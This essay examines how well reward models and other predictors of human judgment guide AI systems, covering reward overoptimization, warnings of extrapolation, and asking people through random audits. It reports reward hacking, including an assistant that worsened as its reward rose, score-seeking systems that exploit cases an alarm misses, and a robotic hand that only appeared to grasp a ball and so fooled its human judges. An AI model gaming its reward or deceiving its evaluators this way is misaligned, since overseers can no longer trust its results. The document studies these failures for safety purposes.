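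Held-out accuracy is a doubtful guide to how well a reward model will work once an assistant is optimized against it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test on which reward models score about 20 points lower than on its predecessor, reports that its scores correlate highly with how useful the models are in training. But *R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on three tests, including *RewardBench 2*. An assistant trained with one kept improving, while an assistant trained with the other got much worse even as its reward kept rising. The test scores would not have warned a developer choosing between these two, though the comparison covers only two models and a high correlation across many models allows for exceptions.

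Collecting fresh judgments helps because the reward model then trains on the kinds of answers the assistant now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the assistant step by step instead of choosing among its drafts. There the true score followed a different formula, $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, with its own α and β. Using this formula and some simplifying assumptions, they calculated that splitting the optimization into *k* rounds, each with a new reward model, adds β*d* ln *k* to the true score. Two rounds add 0.69β*d* and ten add 2.30β*d*, so each extra round adds less than the one before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also describes diminishing gains.

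### What a predictor would need

A predictor that is meant to guide a system's actions in new situations needs at least four things:

1. It stays accurate under distribution shift.
2. It gives a warning when it is extrapolating.
3. It lets the system ask people in those cases and learn from few answers.
4. It helps to separate people's mistakes from their values.

**Accuracy under distribution shift.** Hybrid models have the best record so far. In tests on lotteries, theory-free methods sometimes failed badly when the lotteries changed, while theories did not, and hybrids kept much of the theories' advantage. But hybrids need a good theory, and there is none for judgments about kidneys. A simulator might do better where no theory exists, but researchers have been able to test only people as simulators, with mixed results.

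**Warning of extrapolation.** Theory-free predictors do fairly well at this, because checking whether a new case resembles the training data requires no understanding of people. Using only the descriptions of the lotteries, Andrews and colleagues could largely predict where a random forest would do worse than prospect theory. One can also train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. This is unreliable with language models, since *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that reward models that learned from the same text make correlated errors. With hybrids, a large gap between the theory's forecast and the final one is an additional warning. Simulators do worst, because a simulator that lacks a relevant fact will still produce a verdict, with no sign that the fact was missing.

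**Asking people.** Any kind of predictor can be part of a system that asks people for their judgments, but the system needs fewer answers if the predictor learns more from each one. Hybrids probably have the advantage, because a theory limits what the model still has to learn. A theory-free predictor may need many answers about pig kidneys before its forecast for Anna changes sensibly. A simulator may need only facts about what respondents believe, if it already reasons as they do.

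Learning human values requires separating them from mistakes. A theory-free predictor can't help with this because it has only the behavior, but a hybrid can help somewhat because its theory breaks behavior into parts that people can evaluate. For example, one of BEAST's tools treats all outcomes as equally likely, which looks like a mistake. Another assumes the worst outcome, which could be a mistake or a caution that people would defend. BEAST forecasts equally well either way, so people still have to judge whether that tool reflects a mistake or a value.

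In principle, a simulator is best placed to identify mistaken judgments. If correcting one of its false beliefs changes its verdict on Anna, the original verdict probably rested on a mistake. But someone must still decide which changes count as corrections, which is again the problem of defining idealized judgment.

### Asking instead of predicting

A system that can ask people for help when a decision is unfamiliar does not need a predictor that is accurate in every possible situation, which would be far harder to achieve. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 decisions a system faces are unfamiliar, and its predictor would get half of those wrong. If an alarm flags 40 of the 50 and people decide those correctly, the expected number of errors among the 50 falls from 25 to 5.

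The calculation assumes that cases arrive by chance. A system that searches for high scores will tend to find the ten cases the alarm missed, because nothing corrects the scores there. It is therefore safer to ask people about a random sample of the system's choices, including ones that seem routine. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* tested such random checks during training and reports in its subtitle that frequent audits curb the problem.

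Asking people also assumes that their answers are reliable, which is most doubtful in the least familiar cases. Gao and colleagues note that their experiments leave out this source of error, since the gold model was right by definition. They mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The people judging it knew what grasping a ball means but could not tell that the hand wasn't doing it.

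Judgments about values can be even less stable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values, and that some people reverse their view of what is rational after hearing an argument for the other side. A respondent who has never thought about pig kidneys may have no settled view to report. If answers change whenever the hospital asks again, collecting more of them will make the average more precise without giving the hospital a better reason to follow it.

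A reader of Christiano's post suggested that when a person's preference is unclear, a system should protect her ability to choose, even if this satisfies her preferences less well. The hospital could apply this by making its rule temporary and reviewing it once people have lived with pig kidneys for a few years. But the suggestion doesn't settle who gets the kidney available now, because giving it to either patient denies it to the other.
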